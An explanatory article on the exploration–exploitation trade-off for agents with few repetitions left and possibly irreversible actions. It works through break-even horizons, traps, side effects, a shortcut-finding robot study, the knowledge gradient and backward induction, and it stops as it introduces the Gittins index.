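# Exploration and exploitation when few repetitions remain and some actions are unsafe

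## What choice does the agent face?

The exploration–exploitation problem arises whenever an agent (a person, an animal, a robot, a program) repeats a kind of task without knowing the best way to do it. The agent can stick to the best way it has found so far, or it can try something unfamiliar, which may turn out better or worse. If it tries something unfamiliar, the agent will learn something either way. William R. Thompson posed a version of the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind. He thought it cruel to keep allotting treatments blindly while the evidence about a drug was coming in. Ecologists have since applied the same mathematics to foraging birds, and the problem is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards.

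Much of the theory makes the problem easier than it is in practice. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2013), in *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits*, note that many engineering methods assume that the agent will go on choosing forever. Most methods also assume that it can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that researchers present this second assumption as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in practical problems. Neither assumption holds for a delivery robot that has six trips left and could fall through the ice on a frozen pond along its shortcut.

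### The task and the repetitions left

*Utility-based on-line exploration for repeated navigation in an embedded graph* (Argamon-Engelson, Kraus and Sina, 1998) is about a robot that has to travel between two places, A and B, a set number of times. The robot knows one path from the start. There may be shorter paths, but it can find them only by trying new roads, and travelling any stretch of road uses resources.

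A *repetition* is one complete performance of the task. The *horizon*, N, is the number of repetitions left, including the present one, so a robot about to set out on its last trip has N = 1. The *known plan* is a way of doing the task whose payoff the agent can already predict, like a commuter's usual route to work. A *probe* is one use of an unfamiliar action or plan, which reveals something about its effects, as when the commuter tries a side street to see where it leads. *Probabilistic Exploration in Planning while Learning* (2013) also gives "probing" as another name for exploration. A probe takes the place of a repetition of the known plan, so the commuter who tries the side street still has to get to work that morning and may be late.

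Argamon-Engelson and colleagues say that an agent explores when it acts to increase its knowledge, and exploits when it acts to advance its task directly. Most real choices do some of both, since a commuter who tries a side street also wants to reach the destination. It is therefore safer to define *exploration* as choosing an action partly for what the agent will learn from it, and *exploitation* as choosing the action that looks best now.

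Reverdy and colleagues use a restaurant menu to explain why the horizon matters. The diner is fairly sure of enjoying the familiar dishes but has never tried the others. If the restaurant is in a foreign city that the diner will probably never visit again, a familiar dish is the cautious order, because even if a new dish turned out to be delicious, the diner would probably have no chance to order it again. If the restaurant has just opened near the diner's home, trying a new dish risks one disappointing dinner but may lead to years of better ones.

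The same holds for any repeated task. Any loss from a probe falls in the present repetition, and the agent can use what it learns only in the N − 1 repetitions that follow. When N = 1, it has no chance to use what it learns. It may still order the unfamiliar dish because that dish looks better on the menu, but then it is exploiting. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes a psychology experiment built on this contrast, the Horizon Task. After some instructed plays on two slot machines with unknown average payouts, a participant gets either one free choice or six. The experimenters look mainly at the first free choice, because they control the evidence seen by then in the same way in both versions, while the number of choices still to come differs.

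### What the agent believes and what it could learn

An agent facing an unfamiliar action usually knows something about it. The *prior* is the agent's set of probabilities over how the world works before an observation, and the *posterior* is the updated set afterward. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance at breakfast, then sees black clouds and raises it to 80%, has moved from a prior to a posterior. In Moldovan and Abbeel's model, these probabilities cover both the reward an action brings and where it leads. Even a weak prior can be enough to decide between actions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and could buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. That person needs to know very little about tigers to tell which is safer.

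The *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it. Suppose a family can go on a picnic, which is worth 10 to them in dry weather and 0 in rain, or to a museum, which is worth 6 in any weather. They think rain and dry weather are equally likely. Without a forecast they choose the museum, since the picnic is worth only 5 on average. With a perfect forecast they would picnic on dry days and visit the museum on wet ones, for an average of 8, so the forecast is worth 8 − 6 = 2 to them.

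A free observation never has negative value for an agent that reasons this way, because the agent can ignore it and decide as it would have anyway. The family can read a forecast without getting wet, but probes are rarely free, because an agent that learns by acting also has to live with the action's consequences.

### An invented example

In an invented example of the trade-off, an agent has N repetitions left. Its known plan yields 10 each time. An unfamiliar plan yields 14 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.7. The units could be parcels delivered or pounds earned.

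The probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 are the agent's prior and describe its uncertainty about which of two payoffs the unfamiliar plan yields. The true payoff is the same at every repetition, so if the plan yields 14 once, it yields 14 every time. A single probe therefore reveals the payoff, and the agent's posterior puts all the probability on it.

This is a very small *bandit problem*, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The theory deals with a gambler who must choose among several levers with unknown average payouts. The simplest interesting case has two levers, one of which pays a known fixed amount.

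Real probes usually have two complications that the invented example leaves out. One good dinner may be luck, so the diner needs several visits to judge the kitchen. The first use of a new plan also often takes the most effort. Argamon-Engelson and colleagues make two separate estimates for an unexplored path: the effort of finding the way through the first time, with wrong turnings and backtracking, and the smaller effort of following the path afterwards. Without these complications, the comparison in the example depends on very little besides N. The smallest N at which a probe is worth more than the known plan is the *break-even horizon*.

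*Regret* is the payoff an agent loses compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. Suppose the agent uses the known plan, which pays 10, ten times, when the unfamiliar plan would have paid 14 each time. Its regret is 40, and it never finds out. Reverdy and colleagues stress that regret is defined from the viewpoint of an omniscient observer who knows the average payoff of every option, and that it is more a tool for analysing performance than a description of anything the agent feels or could calculate. Regret also doesn't measure whether a decision was sensible. An agent that probes once and finds a payoff of 6 has a regret of 4 for that repetition, even if the probe was an excellent bet.

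### Three ways a probe can go badly

In the invented example, the worst outcome is a **poor payoff** of 6 instead of 10. The agent has one bad repetition and then returns to the known plan, with its later payoffs unaffected. A disappointing dinner is a loss of this kind, and so are most mishaps in a video game. Amodei and colleagues observe that the agent in a game may lose some score or take some damage, but there is a limit to how bad things get. Bandit theory covers only losses of this kind, because it assumes that pulling one lever doesn't change what the levers will pay later or which levers the gambler can reach.

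**A trap.** Other probes change what the agent can do afterwards. Moldovan and Abbeel mention skiers, who avoid skiing into a valley that has no lift to bring them back up, and a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover from a crash by itself. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, including everything that affects what can happen next, and a *trap* is a state from which no later behaviour can recover a good payoff. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of a robotic vehicle that cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

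The definition of regret includes the words "from the start" because of traps. Some standards of performance compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent in a trap meets such a standard perfectly, since no other behaviour would do better there. But its total loss compared with an agent that never fell in grows with every repetition.

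**Harm outside the task.** Amodei and colleagues describe a robot whose job is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Its payoff doesn't count the vase, so this repetition and all the later ones still score well. A *side effect* is a change to the world that is not part of the task and that the agent's payoff may not count. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives scratched furniture and jostled people as further examples. To write every side effect into the payoff, a designer would have to identify every possible disruption in advance, which Amodei and colleagues doubt is possible. They also note that side effects can be welcome, in which case the agent has no reason to avoid them.

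An *irreversible action* is one after which some earlier state can no longer be reached. Irreversibility is separate from whether an action leads to a trap or has side effects. Breaking an egg for an omelette is irreversible but harmless. Crashing the helicopter is irreversible and puts the agent in a trap. Breaking the vase is irreversible but does not reduce the robot's later payoffs. Water on the floor is a side effect that somebody can mop up. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) counts permanent damage to the environment, as well as to the agent, among the things a cautious explorer should avoid. Irreversibility also does not measure how bad an outcome is. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) criticises testing only whether the agent could get back to an earlier state, because the test ignores the size of the disruption and a chipped cup fails it just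 as a burnt-out kitchen does.

An *ergodic environment* is one in which every state can be reached from every other, so it has no traps. Moldovan and Abbeel say informally that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", but recovery may take longer than an agent with a short horizon has. If the skier needs ten repetitions to climb out of the valley and has five left, the valley is effectively a trap. Whether an environment is ergodic also depends on what the state description includes. If the designer leaves the vase out, the room will count as ergodic even after the vase is broken.

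An agent's actions can have effects that outlast its last repetition. A tenant who wrecks the kitchen on the final evening of the lease misses no dinners there, so a sum over the tenant's own dinners leaves out the damage. *Terminal value* is the worth that an agent, or its designer, places on the state of the world the agent leaves behind after its last repetition. If the designer sets it at zero, nothing that outlasts the final repetition counts. Moldovan and Abbeel use something like a terminal value for the helicopter, which its operators may recall at any moment, perhaps because fuel is running low. Their safety condition treats the probability that the helicopter can still get home as a reward at the end of the flight.

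### Training and deployment

How much a trap matters depends on whether anyone can get the agent out. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually train an agent before deploying it, often in a simulator, where a failed run can end with a *reset*. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) models the reset as an extra action that always returns the system to a fixed initial state and gives zero reward, and describes it as forgiving the agent's mistakes. An agent that can reset has a way out of every state, so if it falls into a trap it loses only the rest of that run. Resets are not available in deployment. Training scores can therefore be misleading, because an agent with resets may do better than any agent could without them. For this reason, the work's benchmark is a policy that does as well as possible from the initial state and never resets.

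Some setups fall between restarting freely and never restarting. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sketches an agent with a limited budget of human interventions. The agent can request one, or the environment can force one when the agent enters a detectably irreversible state. A person then returns the agent to a state from which it can continue. Cohen and colleagues do not assume the agent can restart at all, which is closer to the situation of most agents in real-world use.

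Exploring before the job begins does not by itself provide a reset. Argamon-Engelson and colleagues consider a robot that surveys the roads before making deliveries. It surveys the real roads, so if it drove into a ditch, it would still be there when the deliveries were due. Simulators avoid this problem, and Amodei and colleagues suggest that agents learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively outside it. They expect that some real-world exploration will always be necessary, however, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. A reset also restores only what it covers. Restarting a simulation restores a vase that the simulated robot broke, but carrying a real robot back to its starting mark does not repair a real vase.

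## What is one probe worth when N repetitions remain?

In the invented example, the unfamiliar plan yields 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.4 on average, against 10 for the known plan, so a probe lowers the agent's expected payoff by 1.6 in the present repetition. If the payoff turns out to be 14, the agent keeps the unfamiliar plan and gains 4 in every later repetition, and if it is 6, the agent returns to the known plan. The expected gain is therefore 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 in each of the N − 1 later repetitions.

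### The break-even rule

On average, a probe yields 1.6 less than the known plan in the first repetition and 1.2 more in each of the N − 1 repetitions after it, so probing is better when (N − 1) × 1.2 is greater than 1.6. With two repetitions left, probing yields 19.6 on average and the known plan yields 20. With three left, probing yields 30.8 and the known plan yields 30, so the break-even horizon is 3. With ten left, probing yields 9.2 more than the known plan.

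The general rule has the same form. Let c be the known plan's payoff minus the average payoff of the unfamiliar one, and let g be the expected improvement per later repetition, counting an outcome worse than the known plan as zero improvement. Then the agent should probe when

(N − 1) × g > c.

The zero matters because the agent can go back. In this example, g is also the value of information for a single repetition, since an agent that knew the payoff in advance would average 11.2 instead of 10.

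Writing the rule in terms of gains and losses shows what changes the break-even horizon. If the probe goes well, the agent gains 4 in each of the N repetitions, including the present one. If it goes badly, the agent loses 4 once. So the agent should probe when N × (0.3 × 4) is greater than 0.7 × 4, which again gives a break-even horizon of 3. If the chance of the good payoff were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the horizon would be 10, and if it were 0.01, the horizon would be 100. If the chance stayed at 0.3 but the bad payoff were −20 instead of 6, the horizon would be 18. With the original numbers, a one-off effort of 3 to set up the unfamiliar plan would raise the horizon from 3 to 5.

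The agent should therefore probe at once or not at all. Each repetition of delay lowers the expected gain from probing by 1.2, while what the agent gives up to probe stays the same. An agent that has waited until only two repetitions remain should not probe.

Often the agent doesn't know N, but it can use the expected number of later repetitions in place of N − 1. Suppose the job has an even chance of ending after every repetition. The agent then expects only one more repetition, which is worth 1.2 on average to a successful learner, so the probe is not worthwhile even though the job could last forever.

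All this assumes that the known plan will still be available, and still yield 10, after a bad probe. The rule needs to change when a probe cannot be undone.

### A robot looking for shortcuts

Argamon-Engelson and colleagues built a comparison of this kind into a program for the robot that travels between A and B. They use R for the horizon N, the number of trips, and count each one-way journey as a trip. The roads form a *graph*, a set of places (nodes) connected by stretches of road (edges). Each edge counts as one step, whatever its length. At the start, the robot knows only the positions of A and B. At each node, it can sense which way the roads leave but not where they lead.

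On unfamiliar ground the robot uses a simple search. It takes the untried road that points most nearly towards the place it wants to reach, and it backtracks when it runs out of untried roads. The program decides when such a search is worthwhile:

1. The robot works out what all R remaining trips would cost by the best route it knows.
2. It lists the pairs of known places between which it has not yet searched for a way through. Each pair is a possible probe.
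3. For each pair, it estimates the cost of making the present trip with that search in the middle, wrong turnings included.
4. It adds the estimated cost of the R − 1 later trips by the same route, now without the wrong turnings.
5. If the cheapest of these totals beats the figure from the first step, the robot goes and searches. Otherwise it drives the known route.
6. If the search ends somewhere short of the destination, the robot repeats the calculation from there. On arrival it swaps A and B and subtracts one from R.

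In an invented example, a robot's known route takes 12 minutes. The robot expects that searching for a faster route would make the present trip take 18 minutes and each later trip 9. Searching would add 6 minutes now and save 3 on each later trip. The two options have the same expected total time when three trips remain, including the present one, and searching is better when four or more remain.

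To give the robot prior estimates, Argamon-Engelson and colleagues ran the same search between every pair of nodes in a large set of simulated graphs. They tabulated the average cost of the first attempt and of later journeys for each distance and starting angle.

The fourth step departs from the break-even rule by using the new route's average length for all later trips, as if the robot had to keep using that route even if it turned out longer than the old one. In the invented example, an agent using this reasoning would compare 8.4 with 10 in every later repetition and never probe. The program also multiplies the estimated length of later trips by a factor below 1, which favors probing. Argamon-Engelson and colleagues give a different reason for this factor, which is that the robot may find further shortcuts that the estimate leaves out. They tuned it to 0.4 for one class of graphs and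 0.9 for another because those values worked best, so the robot could not have worked it out from its prior.

### How the robot did

The main experiments used graphs with roads between randomly chosen pairs of nodes, and each result is an average over 100 graphs. The table gives the exploring robot's total cost in 100-node graphs, as a fraction of the total cost for a robot that always used its default route. The edge probability is roughly the chance that a road directly joins a given pair of nodes.

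| Trips (R) | Edge probability 0.01 | Edge probability 0.05 | Edge probability 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Exploration saved more as the number of trips grew, as the rule predicts. It saved most at the middle road density. Graphs with few roads have few shortcuts to find, and in graphs with many roads the default route is likely to be short already.

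With ten trips in the sparsest graphs, exploring did worse than the default, and in graphs with 200 nodes it did worse still, at 1.28 times the default cost. This is a little surprising, because a robot with accurate estimates could have declined to explore, and so should do no worse than the default on average. Its estimates were probably wrong. Its table came from graphs with an edge probability of 0.10, ten times the density of the graphs where it did worse, and the factor of 0.4 lowered the estimated cost of later trips by a new route. Argamon-Engelson and colleagues conclude that the program doesn't need detailed tuning, which is fair for long horizons, but with ten trips left there is little time to make up for an optimistic guess.

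In another test, they replaced the table with a single constant, using in turn the table's lowest, average and highest value. The highest did best of the three. With 100 trips, 100 nodes and an edge probability of 0.05, the full program's cost was 92% of the cost with the highest constant, but only 51% of the cost with the average one. A robot that overestimates the cost of unfamiliar roads stops exploring sooner, and in these graphs overestimating raised the total cost less than underestimating did.

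They also compared the program with two others. One explores first and starts its deliveries afterwards. Mapping the whole graph took far too much travel, so they let this robot stop exploring as soon as it knew a route of length 4 or less. Even so, at the middle density with 100 nodes, the robot that explored during its trips travelled only 42% as far over ten trips, and 71% as far over 200. The advantage shrinks because the distance travelled in the initial survey is spread over more trips.

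The other rival generally follows the best known route, but when it passes an untried road it turns off at random, with probability 0.3. At the same density, the calculating robot spent 53% as much as the random one over ten trips and 76% as much over 200. In a second class of graphs, which look more like real road maps and have fewer dramatic shortcuts, the two did about equally well at 100 trips or more. At ten trips the calculating robot still spent between 42% and 73% as much, depending on the size and density of the graph. Working out which probe to make was therefore most useful when few repetitions remained, because with many trips left even random exploration had time to make up for its detours.

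What the robot learns is also worth less if later tasks don't use it. In a further experiment, where the destination changed from trip to trip, the robot's cost over 100 trips was 46% of the default with two possible destinations and 91% with thirty. In the rule, g falls because a given shortcut helps on only some later trips.

A wrong turn never did the robot lasting harm in these experiments, because every road runs both ways and costs 1. The robot can undo any move by driving back, so the worst outcome is a lot of wasted driving.

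### Later versions of the navigation problem

Meshulam, Felner and Kraus (2005), in *Utility-Based Multi-Agent System for Performing Repeated Navigation Tasks*, studied the problem with several robots at once. In one of their two models, the robots know every place and at least one route between any two, but not which direct roads exist. A robot can test for a road by trying to drive it. It arrives at the other end if the road exists, and otherwise ends up back where it started, having lost effort equal to the straight-line distance.

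The robot's score for a test is the travel needed to finish all the trips if the road exists, times the probability that it does, plus the travel needed if it doesn't, times the remaining probability. This score accounts for the option of going back to the old route, which the 1998 formula lost by averaging. In another invented example, the known route takes 12 units of travel, a direct road would take 8, a failed test adds 3, and the road exists with probability 0.1. The test is worthwhile when R × 0.1 × 4 is greater than 0.9 × 3, so R must be at least 7.

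When several robots work together, one robot's discovery can shorten every robot's trips, but two robots can also waste effort by testing the same missing road. Meshulam and colleagues compared robots that chose their tests by this score with robots that chose at random whether to look for a shortcut. The scoring robots did better in both models of the environment, whether the robots shared everything they knew or only a little, and even when the scoring robots shared less information than the random ones. When the aim was to keep total effort low, a robot with no useful test nearby did best by standing still.

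One-way roads bring back the possibility of getting stuck. In *Exploratory Digraph Navigation*, Mayran de Chamisso, Soulier and Aupetit (2015) consider a robot that may take an apparent shortcut and find a dead end. Their program assigns each unexplored turning a risk value, which the designer can raise to make the robot less likely to take it. The robot is certain to reach its destination only in an ergodic environment. They count only the saving on the present trip, so in effect the robot follows the break-even rule for N = 1. They expect that reusing discovered roads would strengthen the case for exploring, but they did not measure this.

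### Looking one probe ahead

The number of possible plans grows too fast for a robot to plan a whole series of probes and allow for everything it might learn on the way, so Argamon-Engelson and colleagues had their robot consider one search at a time. Caballero, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Graph Traversal*, study a related problem in which a traveller knows the map but is uncertain about the cost of each road and the reward at each place. They prove that finding the best walk is NP-hard even when the traveller knows every cost and reward, which means that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

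The *knowledge gradient* is a general rule for looking one probe ahead. Its original use was in choosing what to test before making a final decision. Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier adapted it to online problems, where every choice brings a payoff as well as an observation. As Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016) explain in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, the agent pretends that the present choice is its last chance to learn. After seeing the outcome, it will pick whichever action then looks best and stay with it to the end. It therefore gives each action the score

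expected payoff now + (N − 1) × value of one observation,

where the value of one observation is the amount by which the agent expects the payoff of its best-looking action to rise as a result. The agent chooses the action with the highest score.

In the invented example, the known plan scores 10, since using it teaches the agent nothing. The unfamiliar plan scores 8.4 + (N − 1) × 1.2, which first exceeds 10 at N = 3. The knowledge gradient and the break-even rule therefore give the same answer here, but the knowledge gradient can also compare any number of actions and handle noisy payoffs. It also works for an agent that cares less about later payoffs, if N − 1 is replaced with a smaller multiplier. If the agent values each repetition half as much as the one before, the multiplier is at most 1, and the unfamiliar plan is never worth trying, however long the task lasts.

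The rule is also used outside slot-machine problems. Powell's web page *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient* describes its use in the search for cancer drugs, where a chemist who experiments on one molecule also learns about related molecules. Another of his pages, *The Knowledge Gradient*, notes that researchers in Bayesian optimisation use it to choose the next test when they are looking for the best setting of a system and each test takes a lot of time or money.

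When payoffs are noisy, one success or failure doesn't establish which action is better. For example, a known action might succeed with probability 0.6, while the agent considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely for an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar action's expected success rate is then 0.5, so a probe gives up 0.1 expected successes. The probe succeeds with probability 0.5, and a success would raise the expected rate to 2/3. The value of the observation is therefore 0.5 × (2/3 − 0.6), or about 0.033, per later repetition. The options tie at N = 4, and the probe is better from N = 5 under the knowledge gradient.

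### When one observation is worth nothing

Now suppose the known action succeeds with probability 0.7 and everything else stays the same. One success raises the expected success rate of the unfamiliar action to only 0.67, so the agent would return to the known action whether the probe succeeded or failed. The observation therefore has zero value, and multiplying that value by N − 1 still gives zero. An agent that follows the knowledge gradient will never try the unfamiliar action, however many repetitions remain.

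That would be a mistake. Two successes in a row raise the expected rate to 0.75, which is enough to change the agent's mind. Consider a plan of up to two probes, in which the agent goes back to the known action after any failure and adopts the new action for good after two successes. The first probe costs 0.2. With probability 1/2 it succeeds, and the agent makes a second probe, which costs 0.7 − 2/3, or about 0.033. Both probes succeed with probability 1/3, after which the agent gains 0.05 in each of the remaining N − 2 repetitions. The plan pays when

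(N − 2) × 1/3 × 0.05 > 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.033,

which simplifies to N − 2 > 13. So it pays from N = 16.

This plan can still be improved, because the agent keeps the new action after two successes no matter what happens later. If the agent instead used the new action until its first failure, however late, the plan would be worthwhile from N = 12. The best plan depends on how the agent spreads its exploration over all N repetitions.

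Two agents can expect the same success rate from an action but disagree about whether to try it, because one observation may change their beliefs by different amounts. Suppose the agent thought instead that the unfamiliar action either always works or always fails, with equal probability. The expected rate is still 0.5 and the probe still sacrifices 0.2, but one success now raises the expected rate to 1. The expected gain is 0.15 per later repetition, so a single probe is worthwhile from N = 3.

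Economists knew about this effect long before the knowledge gradient. Most goods have diminishing returns: each extra unit adds less value than the one before (their value is *concave*). In 1984 Radner and Stiglitz pointed out that information may be different. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* gives the argument. Under their assumptions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero, and since free information is never harmful, any useful information must bring increasing returns over some range. Whether this holds in general depends partly on how information is measured. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) finds that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout, while another, chosen to be unfavourable, almost never does. An agent that learns by repeating a task can't choose its units, though, because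 it gets information one probe at a time.

In the example with the known rate of 0.7, one observation of the unfamiliar action adds nothing to the value of each later repetition. Two observations add about 0.017 and three add 0.025, while knowing the exact success rate would add 0.045. The second observation adds more than either the first or the third.

*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) shows that, because of this, an agent with a fixed budget of measurements and many identical alternatives often does better to ignore some of them completely than to divide the measurements equally. Suppose there are two unfamiliar actions, each with a uniform prior, and the agent gets two free observations. If it tries each action once, neither action's estimated success rate can exceed the known rate of 0.7, so the observations can't change its choice.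 If it tries one action twice, there is a one in three chance that the estimate will exceed 0.7. Frazier and Powell also show that returns do diminish once the agent has measured every alternative often enough.

Edwards and colleagues give the exact conditions under which the knowledge gradient assigns an observation zero value. For an action that looks worse than the best one, this happens when even its best possible outcome would not put it ahead. For the action that already looks best, it happens when even its worst possible outcome would not put it behind. The second condition can lead the rule to choose an action that is worse for both payoff and learning. Suppose two actions each succeed or fail, and the agent's beliefs are equivalent to one success in three trials for the first and one success in four for the second. The first action is better for payoff because its expected success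 rate is higher, 1/3 against 1/4, and better for learning because the agent knows less about it. But one failure would only bring the first action level with the second, so the rule assigns no value to observing it. It does assign value to observing the second action, because one success would raise that action's expected rate to 2/5, above the first's 1/3. When N is 7 or more, the knowledge gradient picks the second action. Edwards and colleagues call such an action dominated, and note that choosing one is never optimal when play continues forever with discounting.

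How much these faults matter depends on the kind of payoff. If payoffs are Gaussian (bell-curved), some possible outcome is always extreme enough to change the agent's choice, so the value of one observation is never exactly zero. Edwards and colleagues note that earlier work, which stated that the value is always positive, had considered only Gaussian payoffs. A tiny positive value matters little when few repetitions remain, because it is multiplied by only N − 1. *On the robustness of a one-period look-ahead policy in multi-armed bandit problems* (2010) presents evidence that the rule generally performs well in bandit problems. For cases where it doesn't, the paper offers an adjustment that approximates looking several steps ahead.

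Before an agent rejects an unfamiliar action because one trial would not change its mind, it should work out how many successes in a row would. If the answer is two or three, it should judge whether the whole run of probes is worthwhile given the repetitions left, taking into account that it can stop at the first failure.

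## How should exploration be spread over a fixed number of repetitions?

The best way to use N repetitions depends on what the agent would do after each possible result, so the exact method, *backward induction* (also called dynamic programming), starts from the end. With one repetition left, the agent takes whichever action has the higher expected payoff. Once it knows what it would do on the last repetition after any evidence, it can work out the best choice on the one before, and so on back to the present.

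In a bandit problem, the levers stay the same from one repetition to the next, but the agent's evidence about them changes. The method therefore treats the agent's beliefs as part of the state. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the term "two-armed bandit" to a 1956 paper by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin, but the problem is older. The statistician Peter Whittle recalled that it took up much of Allied analysts' energy during the Second World War.

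### Working backwards from the last repetition

Take again a known action that succeeds with probability 0.6 and an unfamiliar one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After s successes and f failures with the unfamiliar action, its expected success rate is p = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Let V(n; s, f) be the largest number of successes the agent can expect from n remaining repetitions, given that evidence. With no repetitions left, V is 0. Otherwise V is the larger of two numbers:

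known action: 0.6 + V(n − 1; s, f)

unfamiliar action: p + p × V(n − 1; s + 1, f) + (1 − p) × V(n − 1; s, f + 1).

Only the unfamiliar action adds to the evidence, by producing a success or a failure. *Bayesian Nonparametric Bandits* (Clayton and Berry, 1985) gives a recursion of this form that also covers other kinds of payoff.

With one repetition left, the known action is better because its expected success rate is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the unfamiliar action. With two left, the known action is still better, with 1.2 expected successes. Trying the unfamiliar action first gives 0.5 expected successes on that repetition. The agent then repeats it if it succeeded, because its expected success rate rises to 2/3, and otherwise returns to the known action. Each outcome has probability 1/2, so the expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.133.

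For N = 3, the agent needs the value of two remaining repetitions after each result:

- After a success, it uses the unfamiliar action again. If that also succeeds, the expected rate for the last repetition is 3/4, and if it fails, the agent returns to 0.6. The two repetitions are worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367.
- After a failure, it returns to the known action, for 1.2.

Trying the unfamiliar action is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.367 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.783, slightly less than the 1.8 from the known action. With four repetitions left, the same calculation gives 2.433 for the unfamiliar action and 2.4 for the known one, so the agent should try the unfamiliar action.

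The table compares these values with those of a simpler plan, in which the agent tries the unfamiliar action once and then chooses one action for all remaining repetitions.

| Repetitions left (N) | Known action throughout | Try once, then commit | Try once, then go on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.767 | 1.783 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.400 | 2.433 |
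| 5 | 3.000 | 3.033 | 3.087 |
| 6 | 3.600 | 3.667 | 3.741 |

At N = 4 the simpler plan only ties with the known action, the same result as the knowledge gradient gave. The extra 0.033 comes from the option to change course later. Suppose the first use succeeds. An agent that commits expects 2/3 from each of the three remaining repetitions, or 2 in total. An agent that keeps learning can return to the known action if the second use fails, which has probability 1/3. The expected rate would then be 1/2, so returning gains 0.1 in each of the last two repetitions. This adds an average of 0.067 after a first success, which has probability 1/2, so the overall gain is 0.033.

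### Why exploration belongs early

The known action's payoff could also vary while N stays fixed. For this case, Clayton and Berry use a *break-even value*, the known payoff at which the agent would be indifferent between the two actions. For the unfamiliar action in the example, the break-even value is 0.500 with one repetition left, 0.556 with two, 0.591 with three and 0.616 with four. The known rate of 0.6 lies between the last two values, so trying the unfamiliar action first becomes the better choice at N = 4. Clayton and Berry prove that the break-even value never falls as the number of remaining repetitions grows. If a single use reveals everything about the unfamiliar action, their equation for the break-even value reduces to the one-probe rule.

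It follows that, as with a single probe, waiting never makes the unknown action more worth trying, so an agent that switches to the known action should never switch back. The agent only has to decide whether to start with the unknown action and, if so, when to stop. Clayton and Berry also show that the unknown action is better when both actions have the same expected payoff, at least two repetitions remain, and the agent could still learn something from the unknown one.

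Given the same evidence, the agent may keep exploring early in the task but stop later. In the example, suppose the unfamiliar action has succeeded once and then failed once. With seven repetitions left, the agent should use it again, because continuing is worth 4.217 successes, compared with 4.2 for going back to the familiar action. With six left, it should go back, because continuing is worth 3.590 successes, compared with 3.6.

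If the unknown action was the best choice and it succeeds, it is the best choice next time too. Clayton and Berry credit Bradt, Johnson and Karlin with proving this *stay-with-a-winner* rule for success-or-failure payoffs. A failure doesn't always call for a switch, because, as Jacko notes, an agent that has good reason to think one action much better will often stick with it after a failure.

Sometimes the agent doesn't need to explore at all. Jacko reports a proof by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin that when the success rates of two actions add up to 1, the agent should always choose the action that currently looks better. A success with one action gives the same information as a failure with the other, so the agent learns the same amount from either choice.

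### When the agent doesn't know which repetition is the last

Suppose the job has a three-in-four chance of continuing after each repetition. The agent then always expects three more repetitions after the present one. Trying the unfamiliar action once and then committing ties with using the known action, as it did at N = 4, and the option to keep learning makes trying the unfamiliar action better. Because the expected number of later repetitions never changes, the agent's response to given evidence doesn't depend on when the evidence arrives. There is no approaching deadline to reduce exploration, though it still tends to fade as the agent grows more certain.

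A constant chance of ending has the same effect as *geometric discounting*, in which the agent values each repetition at a fixed fraction of the one before. But many real jobs don't have a constant chance of ending. For example, a contract that has been renewed nine times may be more likely to be renewed again than a new one. In *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) suggests that a power-law prior on the unknown horizon, which leaves a substantial chance of a very long task, would be more natural than a constant chance of ending. He adds that it makes the analysis much harder.

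In some endless tasks, exploration should never fade. Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024), in *Exploration Unbound*, describe a student who guesses the digits of π for money. A longer correct sequence earns more without limit, and a wrong guess costs more as the sequence gets longer. For a version of this game with random digits, they prove that a student who stops exploring at any point, or who explores every time, does worse than the best possible. The result depends on unlimited rewards, infinitely many actions and the game having no last day. With their payoffs, even the best guess at the next digit loses money on average, so a student who knew that today was the last day should repeat the digits already learned.

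### The Gittins index

Backward induction becomes much harder when the agent has several unfamiliar actions, because the value of trying one depends on what the agent believes about all the others. In the 1970s John Gittins found a case in which the agent can evaluate each action separately.

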